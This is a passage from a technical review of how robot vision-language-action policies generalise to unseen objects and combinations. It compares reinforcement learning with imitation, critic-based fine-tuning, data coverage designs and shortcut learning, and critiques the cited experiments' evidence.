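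Both versions of OpenVLA in the main comparison had the same pretraining, so pretraining alone can't explain why RL did better. But it does make the 71.4% harder to interpret. RL may have taught the policy to handle unfamiliar objects, or it may have preserved more than imitation did of what OpenVLA had already learned about cups and glasses. Testing on objects that pretraining probably didn't include, such as the deformed blocks of RGB-Stacking, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

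### Bowls and gloves on a real arm

All the scores of Liu and colleagues above come from simulation. Shi and colleagues, some of them from the same group, took the approach to a real arm in two stages. The policy first imitates a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations. It then practises in simulation by RL while continuing to imitate the real demonstrations, so that it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{real}}).$$

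The second term preserves the policy's ability to handle real camera images. Leaving it out of the second stage cut the success rate on the real arm from 81% to 40%.

They tested π0.5 on putting objects into a bowl. The real demonstrations contained only toy fruit and vegetables, and the unseen objects were bowls and gloves:

| training | familiar objects | unseen objects | relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
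| imitation, real demonstrations only | 71.9% | 25.0% | −65% |
| imitation, real and simulated | 68.8% | 31.3% | −55% |
| imitation, then RL in simulation | 81.3% | 56.3% | −31% |

The advantage of RL was again larger on unseen objects than on familiar ones. This is the best evidence so far that the simulated result carries over to real objects, but it is weak. The rates for unseen objects are all multiples of one sixteenth, so each could come from as few as 16 trials, and the researchers evaluated only one trained policy per method. The simulated training included all 25 objects from the original benchmark, including the nine "unseen" ones, so the two policies that used simulation had practised on many more shapes than the one that did not. A glove is also soft, so it differs in more than shape and colour.

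Shi and colleagues also held out colours, in a task where the arm has to push whichever of three cubes the instruction names. The real demonstrations used purple, yellow and pink cubes, and each test used three cubes chosen at random from those colours plus orange and green. OpenVLA's success rose from 52% with imitation on mixed data to 68% with RL, and π0.5's rose from 10% to 18%. Because the scores combine familiar and held-out colours, we can't tell from them whether RL helped with orange and green. Splitting the existing results by the colour named in the instruction would show this without new experiments.

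## Which training objects help a policy pick up new ones

The comparison of RL with imitation used one fixed set of 16 training objects, so it can't show how the choice of training objects affects success on new ones. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) varied the training set in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*. They improved π0.5 by trial and error in simulation on between 1 and 144 tasks, each of which required the robot to pick up one named object in one particular scene. They tested it on six kinds of object that appeared in none of the training sets: an atomiser, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a remote control and a wine bottle.

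The tasks come from *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark of indoor scenes. An attempt succeeds once the robot has lifted the object by 1 cm. This standard is lenient, since the attempt still counts as a success if the robot drops the object a moment later.

Each training set contains all the objects and scenes of the smaller ones:

| tasks | objects × scenes per object | objects added |
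|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 1 | a box or a spatula |
| 4 | 2 × 2 | both box and spatula |
| 16 | 4 × 4 | cup, tissue paper |
| 64 | 8 × 8 | boiler, ladle, pot, spoon |
| 144 | 12 × 12 | salt or pepper shaker, soap dispenser, mug, fruit or vegetable |

The one-task results average four experiments, two with a box and two with a spatula. Korniak and colleagues chose tasks so that π0.5 started with a success rate of about 30% on every set, which keeps the larger sets from being easier or harder on average. π0.5 started at 28.9% on the six unseen objects, so "unseen" again means only that the extra training did not include them.

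Each unseen object's final score comes from 768 attempts across eight scenes and three training runs. That is enough to measure each object well, but there are only six unseen objects.

### Three ways to learn from attempts

The researchers compared three methods that alternate between practice and training. In each round, the policy attempts every training task 20 times, and the method then learns from the recordings. Most experiments ran for ten rounds.

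*Filtered supervised fine-tuning* (FSFT) discards the failed attempts and trains the policy to imitate the successful ones. It has no critic, so every action in a successful attempt counts equally, including clumsy ones the robot had to recover from. In the main experiments, FSFT updated all the weights of π0.5.

*Best-of-N* (BoN) leaves the policy frozen and trains a critic on all the attempts, including failures. The reward is −1 for every step until the robot succeeds, and later steps count slightly less, by a factor of $\gamma = 0.995$ per step. If success comes after $n$ penalised steps, the total is

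$$-\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma},$$

which is about −44 for 50 steps, −79 for 100 steps and −200 if the robot never succeeds. The critic learns to predict this total for a proposed action. Whenever the robot needs a new movement, the policy proposes 32 short sequences of actions, and the robot executes the start of the one with the highest predicted total.

BoN can help a lot even when good proposals are rare. If one proposal in twenty is good, the chance that 32 independent proposals include at least one good one is $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or 81%. The critic still has to select a good proposal, and BoN can't produce a movement that the policy doesn't propose. BoN is also slower, taking 511 milliseconds per decision compared with 146 for a single proposal. Eight proposals took 233 milliseconds and worked almost as well.

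*Off-policy generative policy optimisation* (OGPO), a method from Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026), in *OGPO*, uses a critic to change the policy itself. π0.5 produces an action by starting with random noise and refining it over several steps. For a recorded situation $s$, OGPO generates 32 candidate actions $a_1,\dots,a_{32}$ and compares the critic's score for each with the group's average:

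$$\hat A_i = Q(s,a_i) - \frac{1}{32}\sum_{j=1}^{32} Q(s,a_j).$$

A PPO-style clipped update then makes the refinement steps that produced above-average actions more likely. The robot does not have to try any of the 32 actions, because the update uses the critic's score instead of the outcome. This saves a lot of practice, which takes far more resources than the computation needed to generate candidates.

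After training, the OGPO policy acts without the critic. Korniak and colleagues also trained it to imitate successful attempts, to keep learning stable. Unlike FSFT, their version of OGPO updated only the *action expert*, the part of π0.5 that produces the movements, and froze the part that processes images and instructions.

### From one task to 144

All three methods improved π0.5 on the training tasks. With a single task, OGPO outperformed FSFT by 53 percentage points and BoN outperformed it by 26. With several tasks, OGPO led FSFT by 43 to 50 points and BoN led it by 15 to 21.

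Training on a single task made π0.5 worse at picking up unseen objects, and helped only modestly, if at all, with the same object in new scenes. Korniak and colleagues call this *forgetting*. The word is slightly misleading for BoN, because the policy's weights never change and switching off the critic would restore the original policy. More likely, a critic trained on one object ranked the proposals for other objects badly.

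With more tasks, the two critic-based methods improved performance instead of causing forgetting. The largest gains over the original π0.5 were 39 points on unseen objects and 58 points on new scenes with familiar objects, which implies success rates of roughly 68% and 88%. FSFT gained much less.

A related experiment found no such initial loss. Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, used PPO to train π0 on computer-generated scenes and tested it on 50 others:

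| training scenes | success on training scenes | success on new scenes | gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 9.6% | – |
| 1 | 94.3% | 53.2% | 41.1 pp |
| 10 | 87.0% | 72.4% | 14.6 pp |
| 50 | 80.5% | 77.9% | 2.6 pp |

Here, training on a single scene already helped a great deal in other scenes. One reason may be that π0's success rate was so low to begin with. A policy that almost always fails in a simulator can learn things from one scene that apply in every scene, such as how the simulated arm responds to commands. Choi and colleagues also varied the lighting, the camera and the positions of objects within each scene.

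Success on the training scenes fell as their number grew, because the total amount of practice stayed the same and each scene got a smaller share. This fall accounts for part of the shrinking gap between success on training scenes and success on new ones. But success on new scenes also rose by almost 25 points, so the policy generalised better. Each added training scene brought both new objects and a new background, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

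### More objects or more scenes?

Korniak and colleagues tried to separate the effect of more scenes from the effect of more objects. In one series, they trained policies to pick up a box in 1, 4, 8 or 16 scenes. In the other, they trained policies on 1, 4 or 8 different objects, with one scene for each object. They tested every policy on the box in eight new scenes and on eight unseen objects. The unseen objects were the six from the main experiment plus the shaker and the soap dispenser, which they left out of training this time.

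With OGPO, adding training objects eventually raised success above that of the original π0.5 on both tests. Adding training scenes improved success in new scenes, but even 16 of them hardly raised success on new objects above its starting level.

Similarly, BoN did worse than the original policy on new objects after training on one or four objects, but better after training on eight. With eight tasks in each series, training on different scenes gave a 6.6-point advantage on new scenes, and training on different objects gave a 9.4-point advantage on new objects. FSFT also improved on new scenes as it trained on more scenes, but it stayed below the original policy on new objects.

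Korniak and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the fact that a new scene mostly changes the image, whereas a new object usually needs a different grasp. Training on a box in sixteen scenes shows the policy sixteen backgrounds but teaches it little about picking up a fork. The taxonomy study found a similar pattern in policies trained by imitation.

The two series were not quite symmetrical, however, because each object came with its own scene. A policy trained on eight objects had apparently also been trained in eight scenes, which could explain much of its success in new scenes. Training with all eight objects in the same scene would show what the objects contribute on their own.

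### Spatulas, knives and forks

With OGPO, success on knives and forks rose substantially between one training task and four, then levelled off by 64. Every policy trained on four tasks had been trained with spatulas, but only half of those trained on one task had. Korniak and colleagues suggest that spatulas helped because they need a similar grasping motion, and that the objects added after 64 tasks were too different to help further.

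This rise alone is weak evidence about spatulas, because the policies also trained on four tasks instead of one and on twice as many scenes per object. Korniak and colleagues made a more convincing, direct comparison by training policies on only a box or only a spatula and testing them on the knife. With both critic-based methods, policies trained on the spatula did better. With FSFT, the more similar object had no clear advantage. Similarity also tended to help BoN with bowls, for which training on a box helped more than training on a spatula.

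But a spatula and a knife have more in common than how a gripper has to hold them. Both are long, thin kitchen utensils. The BoN critic receives the arm's state, the proposed actions and a summary of the image and instruction from inside π0.5. That summary may already represent spatulas and knives as similar because of pretraining, in which case the critic could transfer its scores from one to the other based on their appearance or names.

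To isolate the effect of the grasp, the researchers would need training objects that share a grasp with the knife but look nothing like it, such as a plain bar as thick as a knife handle. They would also need objects that look like a knife but require a different grasp, such as a knife standing upright in a block. Recording where the gripper closes on each object would show whether the policy reuses the spatula grasp.

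### The wine bottle

Between 64 and 144 tasks, the training set gained soap dispensers and salt and pepper shakers, which resemble bottles. Success on the two most bottle-like test objects changed as follows:

| test object and method | 64 tasks | 144 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| atomiser, BoN | 29% | 42% |
| atomiser, OGPO | 42% | 58% |
| wine bottle, BoN | 24% | 44% |
| wine bottle, OGPO | 9% | 12% |

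FSFT did not improve performance on either object. Korniak and colleagues take the gains under BoN as further evidence that a critic carries over to objects of similar shape. They also describe the wine-bottle result as a recovery, so part of the 20-point rise may only have restored π0.5's original performance.

Besides the new bottle-like objects, the larger set added mugs, fruit or vegetables, and four more scenes for each of the eight earlier objects. BoN and OGPO also trained for 15 rounds instead of ten, and total practice rose from 12,800 attempts to 43,200. Any of these changes could have helped with wine bottles. A fairer test would extend the 64-task set in two ways, once with dispensers and shakers and once with mugs and fruit, keeping the numbers of tasks and rounds equal.

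OGPO failed almost completely on the wine bottle, even though it was the strongest method overall. If its best average on unseen objects, 68%, came from the 144-task run, it must have averaged about 85% on the four objects other than the atomiser and the wine bottle.

A possible reason is the way π0.5 grasps. In their own tests of the benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that π0.5 tends to grasp from above, and that a policy that tends to grasp from the side does better on bottles. Under BoN, π0.5 still proposes whatever side grasps it could already produce, and the critic can select one. OGPO may have made those grasps rarer while improving the grasps that worked on spoons, boxes and ladles. Korniak and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they could do so by counting side grasps among the proposals of the OGPO policy and of the original π0.5.

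π0.5 can also have difficulty with bottles when RL has not caused it to forget anything. In *APT* (2026), an imitation learning study, π0.5 picked and placed an unseen bottle in 6 of 10 trials, but in only 6 of 20 when the container and surroundings were also new. *APT* attributes the failures to the bottle's narrow shape, which often led the policy to misidentify it or grasp it badly.

### What fine-tuning on successes costs

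FSFT's poor results on unseen objects depend partly on how much of the network it updates. With 64 tasks, Korniak and colleagues compared updating all of π0.5 with updating only the action expert. The full update did better by more than 12 points on both the training tasks and new scenes. But on unseen objects, it lowered success by 10.6 points relative to the original policy, while the partial update lowered it by 2.2 points.

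OGPO also updated only the action expert, so part of its advantage over FSFT on unseen objects probably comes from leaving the rest of π0.5 unchanged. That can't be the whole explanation, because FSFT with the same restriction still got slightly worse, while OGPO improved a lot.

Other work on VLAs also finds that changing fewer weights limits forgetting. Poyarkov and colleagues, for example, report that LoRA helps preserve what the model learned in pretraining. They consider forgetting a particular risk in RL when the reward covers a much narrower range of behaviour than pretraining did.

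The learning method matters too. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), VLAs that learned a series of tasks by RL forgot little, but replacing RL with supervised fine-tuning caused heavy forgetting. The paper attributes this partly to supervised training making every action in the data more likely, even those that were very improbable under the original policy. FSFT still did badly on unseen objects, although imitating the policy's own attempts should reduce this problem. Both critics also learned from failures, which may be part of what helped the other methods.

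Korniak and colleagues gave BoN a critic that had already trained on 64 tasks. On unseen objects, this critic started well ahead of a new one, but the new critic caught up after one round of practice and then did better. The researchers suspect that the older critic had become less able to learn.

### Less closely related tasks, and a real arm

On LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, Korniak and colleagues trained on up to 64 tasks and tested on 25 others, which often involved different layouts, movements and goals. Neither FSFT nor BoN improved on the original policy in the held-out tasks. FSFT lost much of that policy's ability, while BoN lost very little. They did not run OGPO, the strongest method, on LIBERO, so it is unknown whether it would have done better. The result suggests that new tasks must have something in common with the training tasks, however many training tasks there are.

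All these tests took place in simulation. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between policies' picking scores in their simulator and on real robots, but the π models in that comparison had trained mainly on real-world data. A policy trained in the simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's inaccuracies, for example by using a grip that would slip on a real bottle.

Choi and colleagues tested their approach on a real arm in 12 scenes, with ten attempts each. A policy trained on 100 generated scenes succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 21.7% for the original policy. With a screwdriver, which was absent from the RL training, success rose from 0 of 10 attempts to 5 of 10. Practice on simulated objects can help a real arm handle a new object, but ten attempts per scene are too few to tell which training objects were responsible.

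## Which combinations training must cover, and the shortcuts left by gaps

Korniak and colleagues broadened a policy's experience by adding new kinds of object. When the colours and shapes are all familiar, the question is how many pairings a policy must practise before it can handle the rest without practice. Hill and colleagues held out only four pairs in a hundred. A laboratory that pays for every pairing would want to know whether it could train on ten and hold out ninety, and which ten to choose.

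### Sixteen parts, 256 tasks

CompoSuite, a simulated benchmark from 2022, lets researchers use RL to study which combinations training must cover. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) describes each task as a combination of one of four robot arms, one of four objects, one of four obstacles and one of four goals, which makes $4^4 = 256$ tasks. The objects need different grips. A two-fingered gripper can grasp the box from above, but it has to hold the hollow box and the plate by an edge, and the upright dumbbell by its bar.

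In the benchmark's standard version, the policy receives the positions and orientations of everything in the scene, along with a label for each of the four parts. It gets no image and no measurements of the object's shape, and colour plays no role. A policy can't learn what a label means without training on it, so the benchmark tests only held-out combinations.

CompoSuite used PPO to train two kinds of policy on either 56 or 224 randomly chosen tasks at once, and tested them on the rest. The ordinary kind is a single network. The modular kind has a small separate network for each arm, object, obstacle and goal, and chains together the four that a task needs.

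With 224 training tasks, the modular policy succeeded on the training tasks about twice as often as policies trained on one task each, which reached about 40%. It was also the only policy that could do most of the held-out tasks. With 56 training tasks, the modular and ordinary policies had similar training scores, but both struggled on held-out tasks, and the modular policy did substantially worse. A modular network evidently still needs to be trained on enough combinations.

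The designers also checked whether the policies were reusing the behaviour of the most similar training task. For each held-out task, they compared the training tasks that differed from it in one part and found the one whose behaviour worked best on the held-out task. That behaviour's success rate explained only 19% of the variation in the ordinary policy's results and 3% in the modular policy's, so reuse is unlikely to be the main explanation.

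### One hollow box

In a harder split, one part appears in only a single training task. Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to the hollow box. They trained policies on recordings from an expert that succeeds 90% of the time, using either imitation or offline RL, and compared this split with the easier one that has 224 training tasks:

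| method | 224 tasks: training | 224 tasks: unseen | one hollow-box task: training | one hollow-box task: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imitation, ordinary network | 87% | 73% | 92% | 8% |
| imitation, modular network | 97% | 88% | 97% | 25% |
| offline RL, ordinary network | 65% | 68% | 69% | 11% |
| offline RL, modular network | 90% | 86% | 97% | 14% |

The hollow box can be paired with four arms, four obstacles and four goals, and a single training task covers only three of these twelve pairs. Of the 63 unseen hollow-box tasks, $3^3 = 27$ differ from the training task in all three of arm, obstacle and goal. A policy could master its single hollow-box task without learning which parts of its behaviour depend on the box and which on the arm.

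This is one of the few direct comparisons of imitation and RL on held-out combinations, and it shows no general advantage for RL. Offline RL helped when the recordings came from a policy that succeeded only 30% of the time. With those recordings, the modular network and 224 tasks, it scored 38% on unseen tasks, compared with 22% for imitation. But it also scored higher on the training tasks, by 47% to 28%, so its advantage probably came from making better use of poor data, not from combining the parts better.

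### Nine tasks out of 27

CompoSuite's random splits show that the amount of coverage matters, but they don't show which combinations to choose. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, trained policies by imitation on different choices of combinations. Their main idea, *orthogonal coverage*, comes from the design of experiments. It means that every pair of values from two different factors appears in training equally often.

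Suppose a robot has to put one of three objects into one of three containers and then move the container to one of three stations. There are 27 tasks. One orthogonal set of nine gives each object and container a single station:

| | container A | container B | container C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **object 1** | station 1 | station 2 | station 3 |
| **object 2** | station 2 | station 3 | station 1 |
| **object 3** | station 3 | station 1 | station 2 |

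Training pairs every object with every container once. Each station appears once in every row and every column, so it is also paired with every object and every container. These nine tasks are the fewest that can cover all 27 pairs, because each task contains three pairs. The other 18 tasks contain only pairs seen in training, but their three parts never appear together there.

The share of tasks needed for training shrinks as the number of values per factor grows. With $k$ values for each of three factors, there are $k^3$ tasks, and an orthogonal set needs $k^2$ of them. For ten colours, ten shapes and ten containers, that is 100 tasks out of 1,000. With only two factors, such as colour and shape, covering every pair means training on every task.

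### Fifty-five training sets

Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments in simulation, on a version with four objects, four containers and four coloured buttons. The robot puts the named object into the named container, then presses the button of the named colour. Wang and colleagues trained policies on 55 subsets of the 64 tasks. Every subset included each object, container and button at least once. When they compared subsets of different sizes, they kept the total number of demonstrations the same.

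In one series, policies trained on 4, 8 and 16 tasks succeeded on unseen tasks 0.8%, 24% and 82% of the time. Their average errors in predicting the demonstrated actions on familiar tasks were almost identical, so those errors did not predict success on unseen tasks. A policy trained on an orthogonal set of 16 tasks achieved 78.2% success on the 48 unseen tasks, while one trained on all 64 tasks averaged 78.6%. When demonstrations were scarce, training on the orthogonal set worked better because each task had more demonstrations.

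Subsets of the same size also gave different results. Wang and colleagues counted how many of the three pairs in each unseen task had appeared in training. Tasks with more familiar pairs generally succeeded more often, especially when the policy had trained on 12 tasks or fewer.

They relate this to a mathematical limit on the generalisation gap, measured here by the policy's training loss instead of its success rate. Let $l_i$ be one part of the instruction and $l_{-i}$ the other parts, $z$ what the robot observes and $a$ its action. If $p$ describes training, $q$ describes the test and the loss never exceeds $M$, then

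$$|\text{gap}| \le M\Big(\lVert q(l_i)-p(l_i)\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert q(l_{-i}\mid l_i)-p(l_{-i}\mid l_i)\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert q(z,a\mid l)-p(z,a\mid l)\rVert_1\Big).$$

Each term is 0 when training and test match and 2 when they have nothing in common. The first measures changes in how often each value occurs, the second measures new combinations of values, and the third measures changes in what the robot sees and does under the same instruction.

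The formula separates the sources of trouble but doesn't explain why pairs matter, so the case for covering them rests on the experiments. When the test includes all 64 tasks and training covers only four, with object 1 always going with container 1 and button 1, and so on, the second term is 1.875. An orthogonal set of 16 tasks lowers it to 1.5, a small drop compared with the rise in success from almost zero to 78%. The term is also 1.5 for a set of 16 in which each container always goes with the same button, although that set misses 12 of the 16 container-button pairs.

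### Twelve per cent on everything

Wang and colleagues also tested the 27-task version with demonstrations from humans instead of a motion planner. They trained the policy on an orthogonal set of nine tasks, with 30 demonstrations each. It succeeded in 11.7% of attempts on the nine training tasks and 13.0% on the 18 unseen ones. Wang and colleagues call these similar rates preliminary evidence of generalisation.

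This is weak evidence, since the coin-flip policy in the first section also had no gap between seen and unseen tasks. A policy that followed one part of the instruction and guessed the other two would succeed in one attempt in nine, or 11.1%, on both kinds of task if it made no handling errors. A policy that understood the whole instruction but dropped most objects could get the same score. Separate counts of how often the robot chose the right object, container and station would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

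### Skills the policy has but can't direct

When a policy fails on a new combination, it may lack the necessary movements, or it may have them and use them at the wrong time. To find out which, Wang and colleagues started with a policy trained on only four tasks, no two of which shared an object, container or button. It did well on those four but almost never succeeded on the other 60. They then trained it briefly on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks. Its success rate on the 60 rose from 0.4% to 54.7%, far above what a new policy achieved with the same total number of demonstrations.

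One demonstration per task is very little for learning to grasp and place objects from scratch, so the policy had probably learned the movements already and needed to learn which words went with which movements. However, the 54.7% is no longer a zero-shot score, because every task now had a demonstration.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tested instructions whose parts depend on each other. The robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction named only the second object's container, so the policy had to use that information to choose a container for the first object. They kept the number of training tasks at 12 and varied how many pairings of first object and second container those tasks included. With more pairings, the policy did better on unseen tasks and put both objects into the same container less often.

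Such dependence may help to explain CompoSuite's results. A random set of 56 tasks contains about 98% of all pairs of values, yet policies trained on such sets did poorly on new tasks. The right movement for picking up a plate behind a wall depends on the arm, the object and the obstacle together. For a typical unseen task, 56 random training tasks include only about half of its combinations of three values, while 224 include nearly all. But the CompoSuite policies also learned by RL and had not mastered their training tasks, so the number of factors is only one possible reason why covering pairs was not enough.

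### Every cube red, every cylinder blue

A gap in coverage can also let a policy learn the wrong rule without any loss of reward. Suppose training contains two objects:

| | cube | cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| **red** | train | test |
| **blue** | test | train |

In every training episode, a red cube and a blue cylinder are on the table, and the instruction is "pick up the red cube" or "pick up the blue cylinder". A policy can choose the object by the colour word alone, the shape word alone, or both. All three rules earn full reward in every episode, so more training on the same episodes will not separate them.

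This part of the argument applies to RL as much as to imitation. Trial and error exposes the policy to new grips, positions and mistakes, but the robot's actions can't change a red cube's colour, so exploration never produces the blue cube that would distinguish the colour rule from the shape rule. Which rule the policy learns depends on things like the encoder, the random seed and any pretraining, as it did for the maze agents that chose between the gem and the line.

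Adding the blue cube to training changes this. When it appears beside the blue cylinder, the policy needs the shape word, and when it appears beside the red cube, the policy needs the colour word. Each single-word rule now loses reward. The red cylinder is still unseen, but a policy that treats colour and shape as separate contributions can work it out:

$$\text{red cylinder} = \text{red cube} + \text{blue cylinder} - \text{blue cube}.$$

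If a policy treats colour and shape as separate contributions, training on $m+n-1$ cells of a grid of $m$ colours and $n$ shapes is enough, as long as shared colours and shapes link all those cells together. For example, one full row and one full column make up 7 cells of a 4×4 grid or 19 of a 10×10 grid. This is the minimum for an ideal learner, but a neural network could memorise the training objects one by one instead of treating colour and shape separately.

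### Datasets that hardly overlap

Large collections of robot data can have the same kind of gap. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, which combines datasets from many laboratories and contains more than a million recorded attempts. Each laboratory tended to record a few tasks in a few scenes. Of about 182,000 distinct task instructions, only 165 occur in more than one dataset. A policy can therefore often match an image's background to a dataset and infer the task from that. When Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different dataset. All of these policies learned by imitation.

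Their theory treats the training data as an equal mixture of two datasets. Let $u$ be a factor that matters for the task, such as the object's position, and $v$ one that doesn't, such as the camera's viewpoint. Within each dataset the two are independent, but they can become linked when the datasets are combined. The strength of the link is the *normalised mutual information*,

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)},$$

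where $H$ measures in bits how varied a factor is and $I$ measures how much one factor reveals about the other. The result is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. When the two datasets share no values of either factor,

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4}, \qquad C = H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2).$$

If one dataset contains only red cubes and the other only blue cylinders, then $C = 0$ and the link is 1. Suppose instead that the first contains cubes and balls, each in red and orange, and the second contains cylinders and cones, each in blue and green. Shape and colour then each have one bit of variety in each dataset, so $C = 4$ and the link falls to 0.5. An object's colour still identifies its dataset, but a red object may now be a cube or a ball, so a policy that used only colour would make mistakes in training.

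Xing and colleagues also argue that the link weakens when the datasets share values, which is a sensible rule of thumb. But their formula for this case wrongly puts an upper limit of zero on the link whenever both datasets contain all the same values. Suppose 90% of the objects in one dataset are cubes and, independently, 90% are red, while in the other dataset both figures are 10%. An equal mixture of the two contains 41% red cubes, 41% blue cylinders and 9% of each other pairing. Every pairing occurs, yet the link is about 0.32 and guessing the shape from the colour works 82% of the time, so the link depends on the proportions of the pairings as well as on which ones occur.

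### A third object as a bridge

In simulation, Xing and colleagues trained policies on data that linked the camera's viewpoint to the object's position, then tested them with the pairings swapped. Widening the range of viewpoints in each dataset, or moving the two datasets' ranges closer together, made the policies rely less on viewpoint and succeed more often. More variety reduced success when it also created new links between viewpoint and task. One model's success on swapped pairings fell to zero when each of ten tasks had its own viewpoint, instead of all ten sharing two.

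They then repeated the experiment on a real arm with π0. One camera recorded every demonstration of picking up a tissue bag, and a camera in a different place recorded every demonstration of picking up a snack bag. Both bags were always on the table, so only the instruction and the viewpoint showed which one to pick up. With the cameras swapped, the fine-tuned policy succeeded 20% of the time and often picked up the bag paired with that viewpoint in training.

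Adding demonstrations of a third object, recorded from both viewpoints, raised success on the swapped pairings to 75%, even though the original two objects never appeared in training with their cameras swapped. The policy also no longer relied on the viewpoint. The equivalent in the colour-shape grid would be to keep the red cubes and blue cylinders and add balls in both colours. Two colours and three shapes would then have four linked cells, the minimum of $m+n-1$.

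The size of the gain is uncertain because the rates probably come from about 20 trials each and the new demonstrations also increased the amount of data. In a separate comparison, computer-generated images of each scene from the other viewpoint raised success to 55% without any new demonstrations or objects, which supports the explanation. None of these experiments linked colour to shape or used RL.

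### Which word does the policy follow?

In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six pretrained robot policies by imitation on 300 demonstrations in which each type of object had a single colour: cubes were red, spheres yellow, cups blue, cars orange, pyramids green and stars black. They then gave the policies impossible instructions, such as to grasp the red sphere when the table held only a red cube and a yellow sphere. In this cue-conflict test, the colour in the instruction matches one object and the shape matches the other.

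A language model watched videos of 400 attempts per policy and recorded which object the robot went for. It agreed with human judges in about 89% of a small sample. If $N_1$ attempts follow the first factor and $N_2$ the second, the *factor dominance rate* is

$$\frac{N_1-N_2}{N_1+N_2}.$$

It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no preference. Every policy favoured colour over the type of object:

| policy | factor dominance rate | choices that followed colour |
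|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.57 | 79% |
| π0 | 0.42 | 71% |
| X-VLA | 0.31 | 66% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.23 | 61% |
| Genie Envisioner | 0.22 | 61% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.18 | 59% |

The preference is clear for the first three policies and fairly weak for the others. Like the shape-bias ratio, the score leaves out attempts in which the robot chose neither object. Qi and colleagues also did not make the colours and the objects equally easy to tell apart, so the preference may not hold for duller colours or more distinctive shapes.

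Qi and colleagues made the same comparison for every pair of five factors and combined the results into a ranking, with colour first, then object, position, verb and size. The top and bottom of the ranking are more convincing than the middle. With 400 attempts, the margin of error on each score is at least 0.1 near zero, but they counted any difference above 0.05 as a win. Verb ranks fourth, yet it was within 0.07 of colour in five of the six policies when the two were compared directly.

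### Collecting data against the preference

If policies neglect some words, extra demonstrations could concentrate on those. Qi and colleagues tried this with a two-part collection pattern. One part holds the neglected factor at one value while the favoured factor takes every value, so small objects, for instance, appear in all colours. The other covers two neighbouring diagonals of the grid of combinations, so every value of each factor appears with more than one value of the other factor.

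On a real arm, they compared this pattern with random combinations and with an L-shaped pattern of one row and one column. Each task had a 4×4 grid of instructions, and each score comes from 48 attempts:

| task and number of demonstrations | L-shape | random | against the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| buns, colour and position, 100 | 23% | 38% | 54% |
| buns, colour and position, 200 | 38% | 48% | 65% |
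| pizza, sauce and position, 100 | 35% | 50% | 63% |
| cups, verb and colour, 100 | 38% | 48% | 67% |

Across all four rows, the new pattern beat random collection by 16 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The L-shape did worst, even though one row and one column are enough in principle for a policy that treats the factors separately. Real policies seem to need each value in more than the minimum number of combinations.

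The scores don't show how much of the gain came from unseen combinations, because each one averages over all 16 instructions, including those in the training data. Every pattern had the same number of demonstrations and set-up changes, but not necessarily the same number of instructions. A pattern that covers more of the 16 in training would score higher even if it generalised no better. For the bun task with 200 demonstrations, Qi and colleagues do report results for each instruction, and their pattern succeeded on more of the unseen ones than random collection did.

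In simulation, the pattern matched or beat the others in most settings. It beat the better alternative by 10 points when colour and object varied, and when all five factors varied it did better with 400 demonstrations than the others did with 800. The main exception was π0.5 when verb and size varied, where the pattern scored 51% and random collection scored 68%. Policies neglected size more than any other factor, so extra data didn't reliably help where it seemed most needed.

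It is also unclear whether knowing the preference was necessary. The pattern might have succeeded just because it spreads its combinations well over the grid. Running it with the favoured and neglected factors swapped would settle the question. For RL, the equivalent would be changing how often each combination appears during training, which takes almost no extra effort in simulation.

### When the scene gives the answer away

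A scene can make the whole instruction unnecessary. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, gave VLAs fine-tuned by imitation an empty instruction on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark on which Korniak and colleagues had also tested their methods. In its "goal" tasks, the same scene can come with several different instructions. In its "object" tasks, the scene gives more away:

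| policy | goal tasks, normal → empty instruction | object tasks, normal → empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 99% → 12% | 99% → 96% |
| X-VLA | 99% → 10% | 99% → 60% |
| π0.5 | 90% → 6% | 92% → 22% |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction to pick up the right object, so its 99% score on those tasks is almost no evidence that it can identify an object by name. π0.5 depended on the instruction much more. Grant and colleagues studied five VLAs and conclude that four give the instruction less weight than the image whenever the scene alone reveals the goal. They could still read the instruction from all five networks' internal activity, so the information reached the policy even when it had little effect on the robot's actions.

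If each training scene comes with only one instruction, a policy can infer the task from either the scene or the instruction, just as it can tell cubes from cylinders by either colour or shape when every cube is red and every cylinder is blue. Pairing the same scene with several instructions removes this shortcut. In RL, a policy that ignores the instruction then loses reward.
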